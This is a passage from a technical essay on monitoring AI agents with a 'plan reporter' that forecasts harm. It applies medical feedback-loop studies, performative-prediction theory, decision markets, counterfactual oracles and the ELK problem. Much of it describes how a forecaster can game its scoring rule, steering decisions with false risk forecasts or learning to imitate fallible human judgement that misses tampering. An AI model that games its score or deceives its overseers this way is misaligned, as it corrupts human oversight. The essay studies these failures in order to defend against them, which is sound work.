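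The correction worked well in simulations with a million patients and 100 clinicians. When the model raised the rate of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected estimate of the share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65% of the true value, but the corrected estimate stayed close to the truth in all four scenarios. However, the researchers gave information that the model lacked zero weight in the simulated clinicians' decisions in every scenario, so the simulations provide little evidence about how well the correction works when clinicians act on unrecorded information.

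The researchers calculate how an error in the treatment's estimated effect changes the result. The resulting error is proportional to the number of extra treatments per alert. If the company believed that a backup lowers risk by 25 points instead of 35, it would conclude that 30% of warnings were right instead of 40%. The resulting error nearly disappears when the number of treatments is fixed, for example by the number of intensive-care beds, but only if the estimate is equally wrong for the cases treated before and after deployment. That is doubtful when warnings move a safeguard from one kind of plan to another.

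The method also assumes that each case gets one forecast and that people respond only to alerts. The harm rate among cases without an alert then needs no correction. It would need one if reviewers checked plans less carefully because the reporter had issued no alert.

### Two feedback loops in intensive care

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical case in which retraining reinforces a model's error. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients don't get ECMO and die, and the retrained model then predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital has no outcomes for these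 patients that would show the improvement.

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. They recommend measuring how often staff follow the model's warnings. A drop in apparent accuracy may be a sign of success if staff usually follow them, but it needs another explanation if staff mostly ignore them.

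### A score trained on its predecessor's effects

Scotland's health service met this problem with SPARRA, which estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Version 3, introduced in 2012–13, covers almost the whole population, and family doctors can look up the scores and arrange extra care. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was trained on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see version 3's scores.

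As in the earlier drug example, closer follow-up of people with high version 3 scores could have made their conditions look less dangerous in the new data. Replacing version 3 could then remove that follow-up. The researchers could not measure the size of the effect because version 3 was available throughout the country.

On held-out records, version 4 had an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. About 4,000 more people went on to have an emergency admission or die among the 50,000 that version 4 ranked highest than among version 3's top 50,000. But doctors could act on version 3 when these outcomes occurred, as they could when the outcomes used to train version 4 occurred. That probably favours version 4, so part of its advantage may not reflect better estimates of the underlying risk.

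Liley and colleagues propose giving doctors the higher of the two scores, which slightly worsens AUROC and calibration. Under this rule, if a plan reporter's old version forecasts 50% and its retrained version forecasts 5%, reviewers would keep seeing 50% and keep using the safeguard. The rule works better as a stopgap than as a permanent policy, because it keeps a forecast high after the real risk has fallen and because the higher of two noisy estimates is too high on average.

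### What a silent trial shows

In a *silent trial*, a model makes predictions on live cases, but the people handling the cases don't see the predictions. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran one at Stanford's hospitals with 12 models that predict whether a laboratory test will come back abnormal. All 12 had a lower AUROC on live cases than on past records, by 1 to 8 percentage points. The sodium model's AUROC, for example, fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

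Reactions to the predictions can't explain these drops, because the clinicians never saw the predictions. The researchers suggest that patients had changed, that some data in the archive were not available at the moment of prediction, and that the live system recorded some items differently. A silent trial can help find such problems before warnings start to alter the labels, and it provides a baseline for later comparisons.

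For a plan reporter, a silent trial would have to hide the scores from both the agent and the reviewers. It would still produce no outcomes for rejected plans, and it can't show how people will respond to the warnings. Developers would also have little agreed practice to follow. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variations in how hospitals run silent trials and no clear guidelines.

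In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) suggest a way to study how doctors respond to a prediction before their response can do damage. One doctor sees the prediction and states what treatment they would choose, while another, who has not seen it, decides the actual treatment. The researchers combine the stated choices with the outcomes recorded for each treatment to estimate the *retraining effect*, the change in average harm if a new version of the predictor replaces the old one.

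In the earlier case, a safeguard cuts the rate of harm from 50% to 5%, and the retrained reporter forecasts 5%. Reviewers shown this forecast by the team say they would drop the safeguard every time. The estimated effect of retraining is therefore 50% − 5% = 45 percentage points more harm, so the team keeps the old version. In a simulated example, Boeken and colleagues used this method to estimate an increase of 47 points before any retrained model was deployed.

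This estimate, like others from a log, needs overlap and can fail if reviewers act on unrecorded information. People may also answer less carefully when their choice has no consequences.

### A monitoring procedure for a plan reporter

The following procedure applies these medical results to AI agents by inference. It assumes that the reporter forecasts the harm that would occur if no one intervened, and that a forecast above a fixed limit counts as a warning.

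1. Run a silent trial and record how often reviewers reject or protect plans without the reporter's help.
2. Introduce the reporter to some randomly chosen review teams and not to others. Compare harms per proposed plan, and also the amount of work completed, since a team can reduce harm by rejecting everything.
3. Ask reviewers to record their intended decision on some plans before they see the forecast. This shows which safeguards the warning caused and which they would have ordered anyway.
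4. Compare forecasts with outcomes separately for plans that were warned and protected, warned and unprotected, and not warned. Do this for each version of the reporter and each major kind of plan.
5. Investigate the pattern before deciding whether to retrain.

| Group | Harm compared with the forecast | What it can mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned and protected | Much lower | The safeguard works, or the reporter exaggerates | Whether anyone needed the safeguard, such as by restoring a backup |
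| Warned and protected | About the same | The safeguard failed or nobody applied it, or the true risk was higher and the safeguard helped a little | Whether the safeguard was in place |
| Warned and unprotected | Much lower | The reporter exaggerates, or reviewers correctly recognised the safe plans | The reasons for ignoring the warning |
| Warned and unprotected | About the same | The forecast is right, or it is too low and reviewers left only the safer plans unprotected | The same reasons, and any plans left unprotected at random |
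| Not warned | Higher | The reporter misses a danger, conditions have changed, or people have become careless | Recent changes to the agent and systems, and how closely people supervised |

Suppose that in one month the reporter forecasts a 40% chance of harm for each of 350 warned plans. The company protects 300 of them, of which 9 cause harm, and leaves 50 unprotected, of which 19 cause harm. The harm rate among the unprotected plans is 38%, close to the forecast. Across all 350 it is only 8%, which makes the forecast look five times too high. If harm rates among the 600 plans without a warning also match their forecasts, the most likely explanation for the low overall rate is that the safeguard works.

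Treating all these labels alike in retraining would lower the forecast for the warned plans from 40% to 8%. If reviewers then stopped using the safeguard, the 300 protected plans could cause about 120 harms a month instead of 9. A team should therefore not retrain when the mismatch is confined to protected plans, or when the log doesn't show which plans were protected. It should also wait if harm fell just after reviewers began to follow warnings more often.

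Higher harm than predicted among plans without a warning is a much better reason to retrain, once the team has ruled out careless supervision. So is a mismatch between predicted and observed harm among plans randomly left unprotected. The team can also choose at random which warnings to withhold. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) develops a test that intervenes on predictions to detect whether they change outcomes, and aims to use few labels.

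### Where the comparison with medicine may fail

An agent can revise its plan to get a better score, whereas a patient can't become a different patient. If the agent changes a plan after a warning until the forecast falls below the limit, the executed version counts as "not warned". Some revisions remove the danger, but with others the agent lowers the forecast only by exploiting a weakness in the reporter. Extra harm among plans without warnings could then come from the agent's search, even if the reporter is as accurate as before on first proposals. The procedure therefore needs a fourth group for plans that the agent revised after a warning.

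Serious harms from plans may also be much rarer than the outcomes in medical studies. In the SPARRA data, 9% of the records ended in an emergency admission or death. A team needs about 200 plans in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate of harm has doubled from 10% to 20%. It needs about 23,500 in each group to detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% with the same probability. Counting near misses, such as restored backups, would give earlier evidence, but only if staff record them consistently.

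Randomised trials of a predictor can be faster with agents than with patients. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a trial of a hospital model can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A company whose agent proposes thousands of plans a week, with outcomes known within hours, could finish a trial on common, repairable harms before it next updates the reporter.

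## Rewarding honest forecasts when the forecast decides the plan

A trial can show whether a reporter's warnings reduce harm. To train the reporter, a team also needs to score each forecast, and a scoring rule that works well for weather forecasts can reward false forecasts about plans.

A *scoring rule* is a formula that rewards a forecast by comparing it with the outcome. It is *proper* if a forecaster who believes that the chance of harm is $p$ can't expect a better score than by reporting $p$, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. Squared error is strictly proper. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected loss is

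$$E[(f-Y)^2] = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when $f=p$. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, which someone forecasting rain cannot change. Boeken and colleagues point out that John McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. A reporter that screens plans breaks this assumption, because its forecasts help decide which event anyone observes.

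### Two plans for one job

Suppose an agent offers two plans for the same job. Plan A causes harm 10% of the time and plan B 99% of the time. The company carries out the plan with the lower forecast of harm and scores the reporter by squared error on that plan.

If the reporter forecasts both risks correctly, the company carries out A, and the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If the reporter instead gives A a 100% risk and B a 99% risk, the company carries out B, and the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The false forecast reduces the expected loss by almost nine-tenths but raises the chance of harm from 10% to 99%. Because the company never carries out A, no outcome can show that the forecast for A was false.

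The reporter gains because B's outcome is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example with traffic. If jams on one highway are hard to predict, a forecaster can send all the drivers to a more predictable road by announcing a terrible jam on the highway, and then be scored only on the predictable road.

The problem also arises when reviewers screen one plan at a time. If rejected plans add nothing to the reporter's loss, forecasting a 100% chance of harm from plan A gets it rejected and lowers the expected loss from 0.09 to zero. A reporter whose warnings stopped every plan would have a total loss of zero.

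### Which kinds of training reward the false forecast

The false forecast benefits the reporter only if training rewards it for how its forecasts affect decisions, and fitting it to a fixed log does not. The outcomes are already in the log, so overstating A's risk only raises the loss on every recorded run of A. The reporter may still be wrong about A if the log contains no runs of A, but nothing in training favours that error.

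Reinforcement learning is different if the reward is the reporter's score on live decisions, and so is trying several versions of a reporter and keeping the one with the lowest live loss. In the two-plan example, this selection would keep a version that happened to predict that A was certain to cause harm.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how much the training method matters. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the model's performance, and *hidden* if the model would not learn that behaviour however long it trained. In one of their tests, a model predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is always the best forecast. But if the model forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, so a bad forecast now makes the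 next one easier.

Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to make the bad forecast. The task and the performance measure had not changed, but copies that had made their own future predictable now scored better and were duplicated.

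Even without such selection, an agent can still act on the incentive. In a second test, an agent could earn more immediately by defecting or more at the next step by cooperating. Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method, was set to value only the immediate reward, so it should have defected. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Its current action was usually the same as its last one, so its estimate of the value of cooperating included rewards that its earlier cooperation had produced.

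A team developing a reporter could add a selection step of this kind without noticing. For example, it might train ten versions by gradient descent, put all ten into use and keep the one with the lowest loss on executed plans. Although each version was trained safely, the final choice rewards influence over which plans run. The team can avoid this by comparing the versions on one set of plans that none of them helped to select.

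Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves the copies between separate environments so that one copy's manipulation benefits another copy. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the normal level in both tests. It did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests change faster and further. Context swapping would not help with the two plans either, because the reporter benefits from the false forecast in the same decision, before anyone can move the reporter elsewhere.

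### Executing the other plan now and then

Economists met this problem in *decision markets*, where experts forecast the result of each option and a decision-maker then picks one. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule makes honest forecasts of every option an expert's single best report. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) that this is because experts have no incentive to be accurate about options that nobody tests. For example, two experts who disagree only about plan A will get the same score if plan A is never carried out.

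The remedy is to give every option some chance and adjust the score for that chance, as Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. If the company executes plan $a$ with probability $d_a$, it divides the loss on that plan by $d_a$:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{d_a}\,(f_a - Y)^2 .$$

This is the same inverse weighting, applied to the score instead of the log. On average, each plan's probability and weight cancel, so the expected loss is the sum of the losses the reporter would have had if every plan had run. The reporter can no longer lower its expected loss by using its forecasts to change which plan the company picks. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If every question has some chance of being graded, and less likely questions count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

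Suppose the company executes the plan with the lower forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. The table gives the expected loss for honest forecasts and for the false forecast that A is certain to cause harm.

| How the company chooses and scores | Honest forecasts | False forecast about A |
|---|---|---|
| Always the plan with the lower forecast | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| The other plan 5% of the time, no weights | 0.086 | 0.054 |
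| The other plan 5% of the time, with weights | 0.100 | 0.910 |

Random execution without the weights is not enough in this example. The reporter still does better with the false forecast, because A runs too rarely for the error to matter much.

The method causes many additional harms when one of the plans is very bad. Even with honest forecasts, the company executes plan B 5% of the time, which raises harms from 100 to about 145 per 1,000 decisions. Lowering B's chance to 0.1% would add only about one harm per 1,000 decisions. But the weight would then be 1,000, and there would be a 37% chance that the less favoured plan never ran in 1,000 decisions. A false forecast about A would usually produce either no penalty or an enormous one. Such erratic scores make training slow and unstable. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision-maker's worst-case payment to the experts has no upper limit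 if an option's chance of being chosen can come arbitrarily close to zero.

The weights also require a known probability, so software has to make the draw, and only among plans whose harms the company can repair.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids random decisions by scoring forecasts of something that can be observed for every option, including those the decision-maker rejects. For example, the company could run both plans in a sandbox, score the reporter's forecasts against both results, and execute only the better plan. The reporter would then have a reason to forecast sandbox results honestly, but not harms that the sandbox can't reproduce.

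### A single forecast that changes its own outcome

Even with a single plan, a wrong forecast can have the lowest loss, as in the earlier coin example. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster that knows how people will respond to each possible forecast and picks the one with the best expected score.

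In an earlier example, reviewers protected a share of plans equal to the forecast, so the rate of harm was $h(r) = 50\% - 0.45r$ and the correct forecast was about 34.5%. Expected squared error, however, is lowest at a forecast of 38.2%. The rate of harm is then 32.8%, so the forecast is more than five percentage points too high. Its expected squared error is still slightly lower than the correct forecast's (0.223 against 0.226), because the additional protection makes harm rarer and therefore easier to predict.

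Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness. For any such rule, there is a response for which exactly one forecast is correct but another scores better. If the response is smooth and in a certain sense random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct, except possibly when it is at an extreme, such as 0% or 100%.

They also limit how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes-or-no outcome and squared error, their bound becomes

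$$|r - h(r)| \le |h'(r)|\cdot|r - \tfrac12| ,$$

where $h'(r)$ is how fast the rate of harm changes with the forecast. The error is small if people barely respond or if the forecast is close to 50%.

The probability of a rare harm is far from 50%, so the error can be large compared with the risk. Suppose a plan has a 2% risk when the forecast is zero, and each percentage point added to the forecast lowers the risk by a tenth of a point. The correct forecast is 1.8%. The best-scoring forecast is 5.8%, about four times the 1.4% risk that results from it. A reporter trained to optimise its live score would exaggerate small risks even if its warnings had only a mild effect.

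For yes-or-no outcomes, if the forecast's influence is bounded, a suitable scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to correct as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is impossible when there are more than two possible outcomes, such as no harm, a short outage and permanent loss of data.

Their results concern a forecaster that takes its influence into account. They also show that several training methods that treat each outcome as given, including repeated retraining and gradient descent, produce correct or nearly correct forecasts if they converge. This agrees with what Krueger and colleagues found for gradient descent.

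A correct forecast can still lead to a bad outcome. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. Squared error gives the 10% and 90% forecasts the same expected loss, 0.09, so the AI has no incentive to choose the 10% forecast over the 90% one, though the bank will probably survive if it does.

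### Paying for good results or for accuracy alone

A conditional forecast can be correct in cases where no single number would be, but Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules don't reliably reward correct conditional forecasts either. They propose two solutions.

The first mainly rewards the forecaster for good results. Let $U$ be 1 if the executed plan does no harm and 0 if it does, and let $S'$ be an ordinary proper score between 0 and 1 for the forecast about that plan. The total score, where higher is better, is

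$$S = U + \Delta\, S' .$$

The number $\Delta$ must be smaller than the difference in average results between any two actions. Plan A avoids harm 90% of the time and plan B 1% of the time, a difference of 0.89, so $\Delta = 0.5$ is small enough. Honest forecasts then score 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 1.355 on average. The false forecast about A averages 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.505, which is lower because its larger accuracy bonus doesn't make up for the added harm.

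This method needs no random decisions, but the score doesn't test the forecast for B. The reporter could give B a risk of 20% or 99% and get the same score, as long as the company still chose A. The method also gives the reporter a stake in what happens. Since the company can reward only the absence of *recorded* harm, forecasts that led staff to look less carefully would score well too.

The second method rewards accuracy but not predictability. The company groups executed plans by the action taken and compares the forecast for each group with how often harm occurred. If $n$ plans in a group had forecast $f$ and a share $\hat p$ of them caused harm, the penalty is

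$$(\hat p - f)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1} .$$

The second term removes the part of the gap that chance alone would produce. A correct forecast therefore has an average penalty of zero, however unpredictable the outcome. In the example where the correct forecast is 34.5%, exaggerating to 38.2% no longer gives an advantage.

With the two plans, however, honest forecasts have an average penalty of zero on plan A, and the false forecast about A has an average penalty of zero on plan B. Under this method, the reporter no longer gains from the false forecast, but it doesn't lose either. To penalise claims about plans it wouldn't otherwise run, the company would still have to run some of them.

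### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Boeken and colleagues credit Hudson (2025) with another solution, in which several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is another's loss. The two-plan example shows why competition can help. Suppose two reporters forecast both plans, and each one's penalty is its own squared error minus the other's. For each plan, the company uses the lower of the two forecasts.

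If both reporters falsely say A is certain to cause harm, the company executes B, and neither gains an advantage over the other from B being easy to predict. But either could do better by reporting A's true risk of 10%. The company would then execute A, and the honest reporter's expected loss would be 0.09, compared with 0.90 for the other. A reporter that falsely called B safe would also do worse than the other, because the company would execute B, which usually causes harm.

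The argument assumes that both reporters have the same information. Chen and colleagues give an example of what can happen when they don't. A manager is choosing between two developers, and a market gives them a 60% and an 80% chance of finishing on time. An expert who is paid for improving on the market's forecasts knows that the first developer's chance is 70% and agrees with the market about the second. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires the second developer and the expert earns nothing. If the expert understates the second developer's chance enough, the manager hires the first, and the expert is paid for improving on the 60% forecast. A reporter with better information about one plan could likewise gain by steering the company towards that plan.

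Two copies of the same model would have the same knowledge but also make the same mistakes. If both overestimated the risk of A, neither forecast would contradict the other, and A would stay untested.

### Training only on forecasts that nobody saw

Another approach is to score a forecast only when it could not have influenced anyone. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the term *counterfactual oracle* for an AI that only answers questions and is scored this way. Such an AI chooses each answer as if nobody would read it.

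For a plan reporter, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The reporter makes its forecast.
2. Software then decides at random whether to hide it, for example in 5% of cases.
3. If the forecast is hidden, reviewers decide without it, and the team uses the outcome for training.
4. If the forecast is shown, reviewers use it, and the outcome never enters training.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why this works. The oracle's reward does not depend on what happens in the world where people read its answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world. Wei Dai described the scheme in 2019 as ordinary supervised learning with a random selection of training episodes.

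The method is especially useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If a warning is scored on what happened after it was given, each harm it prevented counts against the reporter, and scoring only hidden forecasts avoids this. In the earlier example, where a safeguard cuts the risk from 50% to 5%, plans whose forecasts are hidden would run without the safeguard, so the forecast would stay at 50% instead of alternating between 50% and 5%.

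Withholding warnings allows harm that they would have prevented. If the company withholds 50 warnings about such plans, it should expect 25 harms instead of two or three. Those 50 cases would let it estimate the unprotected risk with a standard error of about seven percentage points. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that avoids this added harm, in which the system hides answers only in the imagined world that it uses for planning. For a reporter, that would replace real outcomes with a world model's predictions, including the model's errors.

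When forecasts are hidden from reviewers, the outcomes show only the risk under the reviewers' unaided judgement, as with a hold-out set. If reviewers would never choose plan A by themselves, a false forecast about A remains untested.

A second reporter can also bring the problem back. Suppose two reporters score the same plan, and the company hides the first forecast but shows the second. If the second forecast leads to a safeguard, the first reporter trains on the outcome with that safeguard in place. Each reporter then learns from outcomes the other has influenced, and the two could settle on forecasts that confirm each other. The company can avoid this by hiding both forecasts at once, although warnings about earlier plans may still have changed how reviewers work.

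The planner can cause the same problem. If the agent uses the reporter's scores to choose among candidate plans, the forecasts affect which plan the reviewers see, even if the scores are hidden from the reviewers. In the training cases, the planner would therefore have to choose without the scores as well.

Finally, the reporter trains only on hidden forecasts, but people use only the visible ones. This is safe if the two kinds of case are alike. The draw comes after the forecast because, if the reporter could tell in advance which forecasts the company would show, its training would not directly limit what it forecast in those cases. A company that hides warnings only about minor, repairable harms has a similar problem, because its reporter gets no training on the serious harms where people most need its forecasts.

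### Training that ignores its own consequences

A team can also keep all live outcomes out of a training run. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a Predictor that learns from a fixed dataset $D_n$. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from starting beliefs $P_0$ and the data:

$$P_n(y\mid x) = P_0(y\mid x, D_n).$$

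They want the training to be *consequence-invariant*. Informally, this means that no part of it may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers. The rule covers the choice between saved versions as well as the training objective, so it forbids the kind of selection that revealed the hidden incentive in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The Predictor may still forecast the consequences of its own answers, but it can't improve its score by causing some of them.

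The formal definition uses relabellings of the future. Let $\sigma$ be a rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves every event's prior probability. A training objective $J$ is consequence-invariant if

$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$$

for every Predictor $Q$ and every such $\sigma$. The updates during training must have the same symmetry. If two futures differ only in ways that the prior treats alike, training must not favour a Predictor for leading to one of them.

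Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves left or right along a line, depending partly on the forecasts. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't steer the point towards a spot on the right from both sides, because swapping left and right would reveal the preference. It could still steer the point towards the centre, because the swap doesn't move the centre. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the world has. "Data lost" and "data safe" can rarely be swapped like left and right, so for many real harms the formal condition may rule out less than the informal one.

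### What the theorem covers

Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior is itself consequence-invariant. They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate whether releasing it would make a specified harm more likely than staying silent, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind this guardrail still raises the risk of the harm beyond a set limit. At any point in training,

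$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}} .$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any narrow band of randomly initialised Predictors with similar training loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If one Predictor in a million were dangerous in the worst band, and training could multiply that share by at most 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

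The result depends on both numbers being small, and neither can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors. They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

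This argument is much weaker for a reporter that screens plans, because a single underestimated plan can delete a database. If 1% of Predictors make that error, 1% are dangerous. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees little. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and restrict their argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause.

The paper also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, attacks through crafted questions, and several Predictors influencing one another. It assumes, without proving, that the guardrail would keep total risk acceptable. Even a perfect posterior might not ensure this, because many answers that are each acceptable could add up to a serious harm. The paper sets out requirements for the data and training, but does not present a finished, tested system.

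The design also handles forecasts that change their own outcomes. The Predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and separate software decides which forecast to release. If several would be correct, the software chooses by a stated rule, such as the lowest risk of harm. In the earlier example of a database move that operators interrupt after a high forecast, forecasts of 10% and 40% were both correct. Under this rule, the software would release the 10% forecast, whereas retraining would keep whichever forecast came first.

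### When the fixed dataset is selective

Fixing the dataset removes the reward for influencing decisions, but it does not correct for the selection that produced the data. The server company's log is a fixed dataset, and a Predictor that treats the executed plans in it as a fair sample of proposed plans will still estimate every proposed plan's risk at about 6.2% instead of 14%. This forecast would be honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because it follows from the prior and the data and serves no other purpose.

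Their framework can do better in principle, because it models which facts enter the dataset as well as the facts themselves. A Predictor that also sees the 220 rejections could infer that reviewers tend to reject dangerous plans, and raise its forecast for the rejected plans. How far to raise it would depend on the prior, because the log alone doesn't contain enough information to determine this. More computation would bring the forecast closer to the posterior, but the posterior could still be wrong about plans that nobody executes.

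The safety theorem doesn't close this gap, because it measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm. If the posterior underestimates the risk of rejected plans, a Predictor that reproduces that error can count as safe. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

Selection can also return between training runs, because outcomes observed after deployment may enter a larger dataset for the next run, and the first Predictor's warnings will have influenced them. The team would therefore still need a full log and some randomly executed plans. It can add those outcomes without violating consequence-invariance, as long as it doesn't reward any version of the Predictor for which plans ran or how they turned out.

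## Whether the reporter has learned harm or human judgement

A direct translator reports what the world model's information implies about harm, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the evidence. The two can give the same answer for every plan in the training data and different answers for a new plan. A team could therefore end up with the wrong reporter even if it recorded every outcome correctly, ran a random share of the plans it would otherwise reject, and logged every safeguard.

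### Two reporters with the same loss

Christiano and colleagues begin with the training set that a team would probably try first, in which people label only situations simple enough for them to be sure what happened. In the SmartVault example, a weak AI operates the machinery, and anyone watching can tell when it tampers with the camera. The team would hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also report tampering that nobody can see.

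For a training case $x$, let $t(x)$ be the direct translator's answer, $s(x)$ the human simulator's answer and $\ell(x)$ the label that a person gave. If people label every case correctly and the world model is right about it too, then $t(x)=s(x)=\ell(x)$ throughout. Both reporters have zero loss, so the data give no reason to prefer either. If people get a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels wrong, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and the direct translator doesn't. Counting each mismatch with a label as 1, the difference in average loss is

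$$L(t) - L(s) = \varepsilon .$$

With labels of this kind, the direct translator can tie with the simulator but can't beat it.

Christiano and colleagues think that labelling mistakes are the easier half of the problem. If the training method had some built-in preference for the direct translator, it could tolerate a few wrong labels. For example, if 10,000 cases were enough to learn the direct translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would do little harm. They also suggest ways to reduce the damage:

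- The loss can penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better.
- A second AI can point out how a label might be wrong, so that people leave doubtful cases unlabelled.
- Analysts can look for the few labels with the most influence on cases where the two reporters disagree, then check those labels again or drop them.

A reporter that has learned harm is harder to distinguish from one that simulates human judgement when the labels are correct, because both fit them equally well. The simulator may even be easier to learn, because a world model that predicts events in a workplace already has to predict how the people who work there behave.

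### Better labels can produce better simulators

One way to distinguish a reporter that has learned harm from one that imitates a human observer is to find cases where the labeller knows more than that observer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the SmartVault, tries to fool other people watching it, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer would get the case wrong.

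But a simulator of a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, gets it right. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. Christiano and colleagues also consider people who have AI assistants to help them understand the vault, and find the same difficulty. A reporter could simulate the best-informed person the assistants could produce, and fail on whatever that person still didn't understand.

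The organisation behind that work, the Alignment Research Center, later ran a contest for solutions that drew 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to train the reporter on labels from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, $H(1), H(2), \dots, H(N)$, in the hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. The objection is that the reporter might instead learn to imitate $H(M)$, an evaluator somewhat more careful than any in the data but still fallible. Tagging each label with its evaluator's number makes it harder for the reporter to do this, because it must then reproduce the different mistakes made at each level. But the reporter may learn only which labels go with each tag, and then its answers for a tag beyond the training range could be worthless.

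Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested tags of this kind on a small scale in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They trained a language model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and partly rewarded it for agreeing with the user. A tag in each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and the least suggestible evaluators never appeared in training. When the researchers told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, its rate of wrongly agreeing averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without tags. The 21.6% average covers nine training runs. The model learned to use the tag in six of them and went on agreeing with users in the other three.

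The result shows that a model can sometimes extrapolate to an evaluator stricter than any it has encountered. But the model could presumably already add single digits, and people can check the answers. The Alignment Research Center is worried about the case where no evaluator in the series would notice the harm.

For a log of plans, the equivalent tags would be "observed outcome", "outcome with a backup" and "reviewer's guess". They take almost no effort to record and would at least let the reporter learn that guesses and outcomes differ.

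### What changes with hindsight labels

In Christiano and colleagues' training data, people label each case after seeing the actions and a video of the consequences, so the human simulator copies a judgement made with that video in hand. A plan reporter could instead copy the opinion that a reviewer formed before the plan ran, but training on hindsight labels penalises it wherever that opinion was wrong.

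In a study with 200 people, Liang and colleagues measured how much opinions can change once the outcome is known. Participants talked to a shopping chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service out of 5. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, the average rating was 3.74 at first and 2.65 after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. When it was trained on simulated hindsight, the average was 3.69 before and 3.71 after. A predictor of first impressions would have ranked the first chatbot, which was misleading, slightly above the second, while a predictor of later ratings would have ranked it far below. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so even this study revealed outcomes only for completed purchases.

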